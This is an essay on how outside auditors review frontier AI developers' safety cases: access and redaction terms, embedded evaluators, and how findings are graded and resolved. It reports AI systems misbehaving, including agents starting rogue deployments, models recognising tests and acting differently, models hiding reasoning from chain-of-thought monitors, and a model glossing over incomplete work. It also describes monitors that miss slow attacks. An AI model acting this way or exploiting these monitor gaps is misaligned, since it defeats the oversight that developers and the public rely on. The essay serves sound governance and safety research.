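Suppose the auditor finds that the coding agent's monitor catches only 70 of 100 slow attacks, and an engineer mentions that the company switched the monitor off for a week in March. Four contract terms determine how much of this the public learns.

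A developer with a right of redaction can remove material such as the figure of 70 from the report. If the auditor may disclose the redaction, readers know something is missing and can ask why. Otherwise they may read that the monitor has some difficulty with slow attacks and assume the difficulty is small. A developer with a general veto can stop the whole report. Under an attestation requirement, the auditor may publish what an employee says, such as the engineer's remark, only if the developer formally confirms it.

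Anthropic had the right to redact METR's May review and a general veto over it. METR had the right to disclose any redactions and reported that there were none. Anthropic also let METR speak publicly about the review while it was under way, which made a quiet veto difficult because people would have asked what had happened to the review. Anthropic allowed a review that called its own evidence inadequate, so it evidently did not use the veto to suppress criticism in this case.

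A veto can distort the public record even if developers rarely use it. If six of ten reviews are favourable and developers block three of the four unfavourable ones, the public sees six favourable reviews out of seven. METR has said it wants to move towards agreements that let developers request redactions but not veto a review.

The absence of redactions in the May review also does not show what Anthropic left out of its own report, which relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence. It had considered that kind of question in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR read the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version, and assessed the redactions by criteria such as their general scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's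 stated reasons. Readers who could not see those passages could at least learn what an outside reviewer thought of the decision to remove them.

OpenAI kept similar control over METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve. In a pilot at OpenAI the same summer, METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report. CNA reported that they could not independently disclose redactions.

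METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a different arrangement, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how they used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones but could not make them highly robust.

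None of the four companies could veto the public report. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public version and sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before publication. But any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved some of its information for disclosure. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

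The companies therefore gave up control over METR's conclusions but still controlled much of the evidence the public could see. Readers of the *Frontier Risk Report* have to trust METR's judgement of relevance on redactions, whereas the May review stated that nothing was redacted. A company that expected a bad result could also have left before anybody knew it had taken part, which could have introduced a bias like that of a veto.

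METR acknowledges that its relationships with the companies influenced what it published. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety. A careful auditor might drop weak claims anyway. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss, since a customer or legislator may want to know which of the four companies has the weakest safeguards. METR stands by its conclusions but thinks future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

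### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside the company with access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September and spoke of "employee-like access". Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have one-on-one conversations with staff, the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, and full editorial control. *Minimum Conditions* would let companies redact material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, sensitive customer information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators would also have prompt and unfiltered communication with company boards, so that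 a redaction could not keep a finding from the people who oversee management.

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the withheld information. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

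METR is the only evaluator on these terms, the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after that review.

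Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also a partner. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported in September that Faculty's specialists would have access "comparable to an employee's", with details still under discussion. In October Anthropic said that its partnerships with organizations other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR's.

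Reports differ slightly on the exceptions to METR's access. Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic may redact much the same categories from METR's publications, and mentions only "certain" details of architecture. The difference matters because an auditor who has seen a detail can take it into account even if it is redacted from the publication. Architecture can affect risk. For example, a model that reasoned more in internal numbers and less in readable text would be harder to monitor.

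A week later, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, on the website Just Security, whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. METR's terms for access and publication are much closer to the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions than those of its earlier reviews, and they probably allow an audit nearer to AAL-2 than AAL-1. They don't settle who appoints the auditor. UA.News reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. But a bank does not choose its inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and decides which evaluators enter each tier.

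### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main terms at length:

| Assessor | Task and duration | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Subversion by models and its detection; a team of six for four months | For the first stage, selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some researchers |
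| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader test of monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope | Checkpoints from the run, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations; six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the evaluations and relevant results, safety case documents and some researchers |
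| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings to monitor training, find faults and improve alignment | Internal models and systems |

METR can set its own priorities within the reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the scope of METR's work is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's follow-on work would also examine how evaluation results inform release decisions, which outside auditors have rarely been able to establish.

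Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and can list the questions it could not assess. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

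Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A fair argument for this rule is that an employee may be mistaken or know only part of a story. Apollo's right to report a refusal also makes it harder for OpenAI to hide an awkward fact.

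The restrictions on whom Apollo may talk to are more troubling. OpenAI selects the employees in advance, though it says that assessors can ask to speak to others. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone who wasn't selected approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to mention the week without a monitor could not do so without the company knowing, and might keep quiet. Apollo could not report this as it could a refused attestation, because it would not know about it.

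Critics compare these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz considers the four projects valuable but notes that none checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. According to Mowshowitz, another of the three, Mikita Balesni, spent part of his last week at the company watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and wondered why they needed to, given Altman's public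 commitment. OpenAI said it fired the three over inappropriate sharing of information during outside safety work. Mowshowitz thinks the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

These former employees have a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point. A six-week project with researchers OpenAI has approved in advance is not employee-like access. It also falls short of the conditions that Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed in a personal capacity two months earlier.

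According to ITPro, OpenAI said the agreements support a different promise, its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of six companies signed this voluntary document in September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That is a much weaker requirement, and the November agreements plausibly meet it. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

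### Security and trade secrets

Developers' two main reasons to limit access and publication are trade secrets and security. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. According to CNA, companies also worry that evaluators who have worked inside one developer could take proprietary information to a rival. A detailed account of how to get past a monitor is useful to attackers until the developer fixes the weakness, and every outside organisation with internal access gives them another target.

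This second concern has some basis. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either incident. To limit such risks, METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six confidentiality levels and restricts the most sensitive material to a few people. Some auditors may be unable to do the same, and the Frontier Model Forum says few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

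Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists who test their systems. They suggest that a developer could show a few members of the audit team its most sensitive information on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could analyse or summarise the material for the auditor. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack found their own AI agents unreliable at such work, so an auditor would have to treat these summaries with caution.

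Trade secrets and security are good reasons to redact a line of code or a detail of architecture, but weaker reasons to forbid an auditor from disclosing that a redaction exists. They also do not easily justify a veto over a whole report, since Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings and kept only the right to make narrow redactions.

An auditor and a developer can each keep some secrets from the other during a test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini. Google could not see AVERI's questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Both parties approved the code in advance, and the encrypted questions and weights then went into a sealed computing environment at Google. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.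 It gave Google a confidential report, and the public received no safety score for Gemini.

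## How findings are graded

An auditor who finds defects in a safety case has to tell readers which ones matter. METR grades each defect by how much it threatens the developer's conclusion. Financial auditors grade a weakness in a company's controls by the errors it could let through. The two methods can give very different grades to the same defect.

### METR's scale

METR used one scale for its reviews of two Anthropic reports on Claude Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026. Each issue receives one of three grades:

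- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
- A significant issue adds meaningful uncertainty about a claim or sub-claim, but METR does not think it affects the key conclusion.
- A critical issue is likely to affect the key conclusion.

In the coding agent example, a misprint in a table of results would be a minor issue. If the testers had planted harmful actions in only two of the five programming languages the agent uses, the auditor might grade the gap as significant, while still expecting the monitor to work in the other three. If the monitor missed most slow attacks, the issue would be critical, because the top claim depends on the monitor.

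METR also sorts issues by kind. Adequacy of information concerns whether the developer explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. Analytical rigour concerns whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer was realistic about the strength of its evidence. METR then states separately whether it agrees with each major claim. It may use evidence from other sources to decide, so it can agree with a claim that the developer has failed to support.

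On the first two dimensions, a claim takes the grade of its worst issue. If METR found no issues or only minor ones, it marks the claim "sufficient". METR marks a claim critical only if an issue makes it significantly disagree with the key conclusion. This differs slightly from the definition for a single issue, because a gap in an argument may be large enough to undermine the conclusion, but an auditor who can fill the gap from their own knowledge will not disagree with the conclusion.

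### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research and development as "very low". A model that could do research on its own might speed up a technical field enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or might cause a catastrophe itself if it had dangerous aims. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields and was not very close to doing so. It used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields, and considered this enough to call the risk low for now.

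Anthropic's tests no longer gave much support to this argument. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic (2026) reported that the model had crossed the thresholds on most of one set of research tasks. In one task, the model used an experimental set-up to make a piece of low-level code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. On a second set of tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, but the model scored 0.6124. Anthropic did find many real tasks that the model failed and a new researcher would have found straightforward, but it still called its case for ruling out the ability "more tenuous than for any previous model".

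The argument therefore rested mostly on the staff survey. At first, 11 of the 16 employees thought the model was unlikely to reach the threshold within three months, 3 thought it likely and 2 thought it already had. Anthropic followed up with the other five, several of whom had given answers elsewhere that did not fit well with this one. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

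Anthropic had a reason to query these answers, but it didn't describe following up in the same way with the other 11, some of whom may have had too hard a threshold in mind. Correcting mistakes in only one direction biases the result even if every correction is right. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz had already responded "Yikes" to Anthropic relying on a staff survey at all.

After dropping two issues that it expected Anthropic to fix, METR listed seven in its May review, all of them about analytical rigour:

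| Issue | Grade |
|---|---|
| The most reassuring answer covered every probability below 50 per cent | Significant |
| Employees may be poor judges of how AI affects their own work | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it | Significant |
| Following up the five employees may have pushed them towards reassuring answers | Minor |
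| The survey's title and wording may have had the same effect | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |

METR graded the small sample as minor. If one in ten of the technical staff thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19 per cent of the time. But a bigger sample would not have fixed the main fault, because even a thousand people ticking a box that covers probabilities up to 50 per cent cannot show that the probability is very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting people write in any percentage.

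METR doubts employees' judgement because of its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. It was especially sceptical about people who had spent little time with the model. Anthropic had deliberately included such people because its heaviest users might have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. The employees' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent. That range might reflect real differences between jobs, or some employees might have been guessing.

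The other two significant issues would remain even if the survey had been perfect. First, METR thought AI research was probably an early indicator for other fields, but it wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence from each field. Second, METR described a company in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the direction of research. Anthropic's claim about the model would be true there because research is not fully automated, but progress could still accelerate enough to be dangerous.

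METR picked out five claims from Anthropic's report and agreed with four, including the claim about the model's abilities and the final conclusion that the risk was very low. It was uncertain about the claim connecting those two, that the lack of full automation is enough to consider the risk low.

### A true conclusion with a failed argument

METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests, early results from a test called MirrorCode, and the model's record in public use. In the months the model had been public, there had been no credible report that it was largely automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had privately supplied examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of its use inside the company. METR found this material useful but still needed evidence from outside Anthropic.

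If METR had seen only the original report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It would have asked for much more information and, if the answers had not reassured it, graded some issues as critical. The survey was as weak in May as it had been in February, but what METR knew from other sources kept it from grading any issue as critical.

The same thing could happen with the coding agent. Suppose the company runs it for three months with a monitor that misses slow attacks, and nothing goes wrong because the agent never attempts one. An auditor who arrives after that may believe the agent is unlikely to do serious damage and may downgrade the finding from critical to significant, even though the monitor still misses slow attacks and the next agent might try them.

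The outside evidence also came too late for the decision to release Opus 4.6, because months of uneventful public use can only follow a release. Nor can a developer assume that such evidence will exist for the next model. METR's conclusion applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an internal model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Anthropic had no plans to release that model, so there would be no record of public use to make up for a weak argument.

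METR has a good reason to grade issues as it does. Most readers want to know whether the model is dangerous, and a reviewer who ignored outside evidence could alarm them about a harmless one. METR also disclosed the failure of Anthropic's argument. In its summary, it plainly describes the evidence as inadequate, and its table shows significant issues beside claims it agrees with. But a developer that quoted only the grades could truthfully report that METR had found no critical issues, and most people would take that to mean the argument was sound.

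### What a financial auditor calls a material weakness

Auditors of American listed companies also examine internal controls, the checks a company uses to prevent or catch errors in its accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets their rules. The most serious grade auditors can give is "material weakness". CFGI's *CFO's Guide to Significant Deficiencies and Material Weaknesses* quotes the board's definition: a deficiency, or combination of deficiencies, that leaves a "reasonable possibility" that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A material misstatement is an error large enough to matter to investors.

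Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the severity of a deficiency depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error and on how large the error could be, not on whether an error has occurred. If one clerk can approve and pay invoices without a second signature, the company may have a material weakness even though the clerk is honest and the accounts are correct. A single material weakness prevents the auditor from calling the company's controls effective.

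An auditor applying this test to Anthropic's survey would ask whether the survey could plausibly miss a model able to automate research. METR had more or less answered that question two months earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the same survey. METR did not think that asking a small group of employees would reliably catch worrying new abilities. By Anthropic's own account, missing one could cause catastrophic harm. The survey is therefore a material weakness under this test, regardless of what Opus 4.6 can do.

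Financial auditors must also consider compensating controls, which are other checks that might catch what the deficient one misses. These count only if they are precise enough to prevent or detect a material error. Anthropic could point to its internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and to the real tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed. METR gave Anthropic some credit for evidence of this sort but didn't find it sufficient, so such evidence probably would not qualify. A few months of public use without incident would not count as a control, since it would detect a dangerous model only after release.

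The grade also determines who is told about a problem. The PCAOB requires the auditor to report every material weakness in writing to management and to the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts. For the least serious deficiencies, the auditor writes to management and tells the committee it has done so. Under METR's definitions, a grade does not determine who is told.

The comparison with accounting is imperfect. A company uses the same controls for every set of accounts, so a weakness found this year could also affect next year's accounts. A safety case covers one system, and faults in its argument matter less once the conclusion has proved true, provided the developer never reuses the argument. However, Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months and will be tempted to reuse its methods.

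A harder problem is that AI safety cases often concern enormous harms. If an auditor counted even a remote chance of missing one as a "reasonable possibility", almost every gap would be a material weakness, and readers could not use the grade to tell which gaps were more serious. *AS 2201* lets financial auditors judge what is reasonable without putting a number on it, but AI auditors lack the decades of practice that financial auditors have.

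An AI auditor could give each finding two grades, one for its effect on the present conclusion and one for what the faulty method could miss if the developer used it again. The survey's 50 per cent box would then be graded significant for its present effect and critical for reuse. Adding the second grade would take little extra work, and a later reader could see at once that Anthropic should not rely on the same question for its next model.

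### Minor findings that add up

By definition, a material weakness can be a combination of deficiencies. When several deficiencies affect the same account, the auditor has to decide whether together they amount to a material weakness, even if each is less serious by itself.

METR grades each claim by its worst single issue. In the sabotage review, METR raised four minor issues about Anthropic's claim that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6, and marked the claim sufficient for both rigour and information. METR agreed with the claim, so the mark was probably right. But forty minor issues would have led to the same mark unless the reviewer considered their total effect.

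A small calculation shows how minor findings can defeat a safety case. Suppose the company accepts the coding agent if no more than 10 per cent of harmful actions would get past its safeguards. Its test suggests 4 per cent. The auditor then makes three findings:

- The monitor does not run on the machines that handle 3 per cent of the agent's actions.
- In 3 per cent of cases, the monitor's warning arrives after the action has already run.
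- The people who check suspicious actions wrongly approve 3 per cent of the harmful ones.

If these failures are independent, any one of them raises the share that gets through to about 7 per cent, any two to just under 10 per cent, and all three to 12.4 per cent (1 − 0.96 × 0.97^3 ≈ 0.124). An auditor who graded the findings one at a time would call each of them minor and pass a safety case that fails by the company's own standard.

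Few findings come with percentages that an auditor can multiply, so someone has to judge whether they reinforce one another, as several in the May review clearly do. The survey's wording and the selective follow-up could both have pushed employees towards reassuring answers, and the 50 per cent box would have hidden any remaining doubts. METR considered the faults together in its text and concluded that the survey could not show dangerous abilities to be very unlikely, but it did not grade the combination.

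Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. In the sabotage review, METR objected to particular pieces of the evidence, then recorded as a separate significant issue that the evidence as a whole did not strongly support the claim. It marked its own agreement as "uncertain". Any auditor could copy this method, which requires no arithmetic and puts the combined effect of the objections on the record as a finding the developer has to answer.

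A count of findings can also understate the damage to a safety case, because one defect may weaken several claims. METR thought Anthropic's alignment assessment was not sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognise a test and behave differently. METR recorded the effect on Anthropic's risk pathways as one significant issue, but that issue weakened the argument for three of the eight pathways by which Anthropic thought sabotage might lead to catastrophe. An auditor should therefore note which claims each finding affects before counting the findings.

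### Who may change a grade

The auditor sets the grade, but the developer may have information that should change it. METR first graded its issue with Anthropic's account of its search for training tasks that reward a model for seeking power as significant. Anthropic then privately supplied more results and described a human review, and METR lowered the grade to minor. METR also learned that the automated search had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, though Anthropic had done a basic manual check of those.

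METR removed some other issues and labelled them as resolved by private correspondence. One concerned a test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that nobody would notice. METR had wanted Anthropic to publish the score, but dropped the issue when Anthropic confirmed privately that the score was low. Readers can see from the label that a grade has changed and roughly why, but they cannot check the information behind the change, and sometimes METR could not either. METR wrote that in its 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, it had to assume good faith for many of the company's answers, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. An auditor should be more reluctant to lower a grade on the developer's word than after examining the results itself.

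Private answers do not always help the developer. Anthropic told METR that its own experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a suspicious side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model on this point, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

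A developer can also change a grade by revising its safety case, because the grade applies to the argument. Anthropic revised its sabotage report in response to METR's comments, and the second version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raised its grade for the claim that training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals from "significant issue(s)" to "sufficient", although the model was the same.

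The importance of a defect also depends on the argument around it. In the sabotage review, METR graded Anthropic's statement that "0 of 16" employees thought the model met the threshold as a minor overstatement. METR graded a very similar statement as significant in May, when the survey was the main evidence and METR had learned that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. That grade stood until Anthropic agreed to correct the statement. A developer therefore can't assume that a grade from one safety case will apply to the next.

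Companies have an interest in lower grades. CFGI, a consultancy, warns finance directors that they may lose investors' confidence and pay higher audit fees because of a material weakness. Anthropic received METR's draft list of disagreements on 25 March, a month before the final review, and could veto publication. METR does not report any pressure over the grades, and it needed the company's comments to correct factual mistakes. But the auditor has to make the final decision on a grade, because a developer that could regrade findings could downgrade a critical issue to minor without fixing it.

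Accounting has a separate, voluntary procedure for showing that a serious problem is gone. Under PCAOB's *AS 6115*, a company may ask an auditor to report whether a material weakness still exists on a particular date. When PCAOB consulted on *Auditing Standard No. 4*, which covered the same subject, several people objected to the phrase "has been eliminated". They feared readers would assume nothing was wrong, although less serious deficiencies might remain in the same area.

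If the coding agent's repaired monitor now catches 93 of 100 slow attacks, the auditor may reasonably lower the finding from critical to minor. The monitor still misses seven, so the finding should stay open at the lower grade until the company either fixes the remaining gaps or accepts the risk.

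## What the developer's written resolution does

A developer that receives a finding can repair the fault, correct the text of its safety case, dispute the finding, accept the risk or promise to act later. The developer should make clear in its written resolution which of these it is doing, because each needs different evidence before the finding can close. The entries below are invented answers to findings about the coding agent.

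| Answer | Model entry | What would justify closure |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | "The monitor did not run on the machines that handle 3 per cent of the agent's actions. We installed it there on 4 March." | Someone outside the team plants harmful actions on those machines and finds that the monitor catches them as often as elsewhere. |
| Corrected text | "We claimed that the monitor stops harmful actions. We now claim only that it stops harmful single commands." | The new wording appears in the safety case, and the top claim still follows from it. |
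| Dispute | "The auditor thinks the agent could attack slowly. It cannot, because each session ends after ten minutes and the agent has no memory of earlier ones." | The auditor confirms both facts, checks that the agent cannot leave notes for itself in files, and withdraws the finding. |
| Accepted risk | "The retrained monitor misses 7 of 100 slow attacks. The head of security accepts this until 1 June, because engineers review all the agent's code before using it." | The entry gives the size of the remaining risk, the reason for accepting it, the person responsible and an end date. |
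| Promise | "By 1 May we will test the monitor in the three programming languages we left out." | Nothing yet. The finding stays open until the company has run the tests and an outsider has checked the results. |

The narrower claim about single commands is true, but the safety case now contains nothing about slow attacks, so the top claim no longer follows. The edit did not make the agent any less dangerous. The company could add another safeguard or also weaken the top claim. If it weakens the top claim, whoever approved the agent based on the old one needs to decide again whether to approve it.

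### Seventeen recommendations for gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b with open weights, which would let anyone download and retrain the model. OpenAI therefore retrained a copy as an attacker might, to see whether it would reach the company's "High" threshold for dangerous ability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, 6 of them urgent. OpenAI had limited METR to recommendations about testing that concerned catastrophic risk and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. An earlier version of its guidelines had also invited suggestions for safeguards.

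OpenAI told METR which recommendations it had adopted and gave its reasons for not adopting the others. It put the number adopted at 9. METR's own table adds up to 8, and the difference may be an urgent request that METR considers only partly met. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent requests:

| Urgent request | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Check the robustness of ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols | An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance; OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models |
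| Retrain the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | OpenAI added protocols into which another model, o3, had inserted errors |
| Show how biology and cybersecurity scores change with more computing power at test time | OpenAI published this for one evaluation |
| State the computing power, expertise and data that an attacker is assumed to have | OpenAI defined these in its paper |
| Report how often the model refuses before and after retraining, and separate refusals from inability | OpenAI published graphs for a version trained only to stop refusing, and described that training |
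| Publish clear criteria for "High", and justify them and the use of ProtocolQA | OpenAI explained its use of ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

The work on ProtocolQA fixed a problem in the evidence but did not change the model. o3 was close to the "High" threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, every one except ProtocolQA. An error in that test could therefore have affected whether OpenAI classified a model as dangerous.

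Other answers were less complete than the count of "five of six implemented" suggests. METR had asked for the computing-power graphs for both the biology and cybersecurity evaluations and received them for only one, but still counted the request as implemented.

METR was right to record its request about the criteria as only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it decides through "a holistic process" covering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning pass marks fixed in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them. Fixing a pass mark in advance prevents a developer from changing it after seeing the score, but an outsider who has seen neither the mark nor the date it was set has to take the developer's word for it.

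OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had compared an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version to show how the company followed up on the request for criteria. OpenAI, which treats drafts as confidential, asked METR to remove the comparison. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions, but comparing two versions is the most direct way to show what a developer changed in response to a finding, and readers of the post lost that information.

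### What a question can uncover

Written answers can also expose mistakes that neither party knew about. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, as practice for the more formal cases its policy would require for later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm in writing. Several concerned the chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to omit the reasoning but still act on it, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought would then miss the danger.

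Anthropic first answered that its training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the chain of thought. METR's request for details prompted Anthropic to check, and it found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of the report. METR could not have found this in the text it had received, because the people who supplied the first answer evidently believed it.

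The correction did not change Opus 4, which Anthropic had already trained and released, but it may have helped later models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that their work with METR and an internal review team supported training changes intended to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

METR also tried to check the written answers against what employees believed. Anthropic let it hold one-to-one interviews with volunteers who had not seen the company's responses, but METR completed only one before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistency, though one interview is weak evidence about a long list of technical assumptions.

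An earlier draft of METR's review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version contains 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic's answers and revisions must have removed more than 11. The published review gives both sets of totals but does not list the removed issues, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic corrected an error, supplied better evidence or merely deleted a sentence.

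### Two reviews of the same report

METR kept a better record in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the text it received on 11 February and another of a revised text dated 3 March. An appendix to the second review reprints each issue that the revision removed: two significant, six minor and one already settled in private correspondence.

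One of the two significant issues concerned Anthropic's argument that training was unlikely to have given the model dangerous goals. The argument focused on reinforcement learning, and METR pointed out that such goals might also arise earlier in training. In the other, METR asked Anthropic to specify which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in testable claims. Two of the minor issues were only that Anthropic had not explained the reasoning behind a sentence.

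A revision that adds a testable claim about the abilities needed for sabotage gives the next auditor something to check, and may show the developer that it lacks a test. But Anthropic could resolve all eight issues without changing the model or its safeguards, and it delivered the revised report six days after receiving METR's draft.

One of the minor issues concerned a statement in the February text that none of the exceptions Anthropic knew of involved an apparent attempt to hide what was happening from a monitor that could read the model's reasoning. METR had noticed that Opus 4.6 often made excuses for incomplete work, for instance by calling a result "directionally correct", and thought this might indicate a tendency to conceal. The revision removed the issue but not the behaviour, which METR still lists in the same document among its examples of clear misalignment.

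How METR sorts its criticisms makes this outcome more likely. Its issues concern a report's information or reasoning, so a developer can often answer them by editing the report. METR lists proposed changes to safeguards separately, as recommendations. For example, the review of the revised text recommends that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent of activity. It also recommends using several different models for important automated checks, since a single model might miss a problem or collude. Neither proposal counts as an issue, so every issue can be closed while the monitor still covers 10 per cent of activity.

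### Findings removed in advance

In May 2026 METR again published two reviews, this time of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) based the original review on the report as it stood on 27 April. The updated review accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, and METR published both reviews before those changes appeared.

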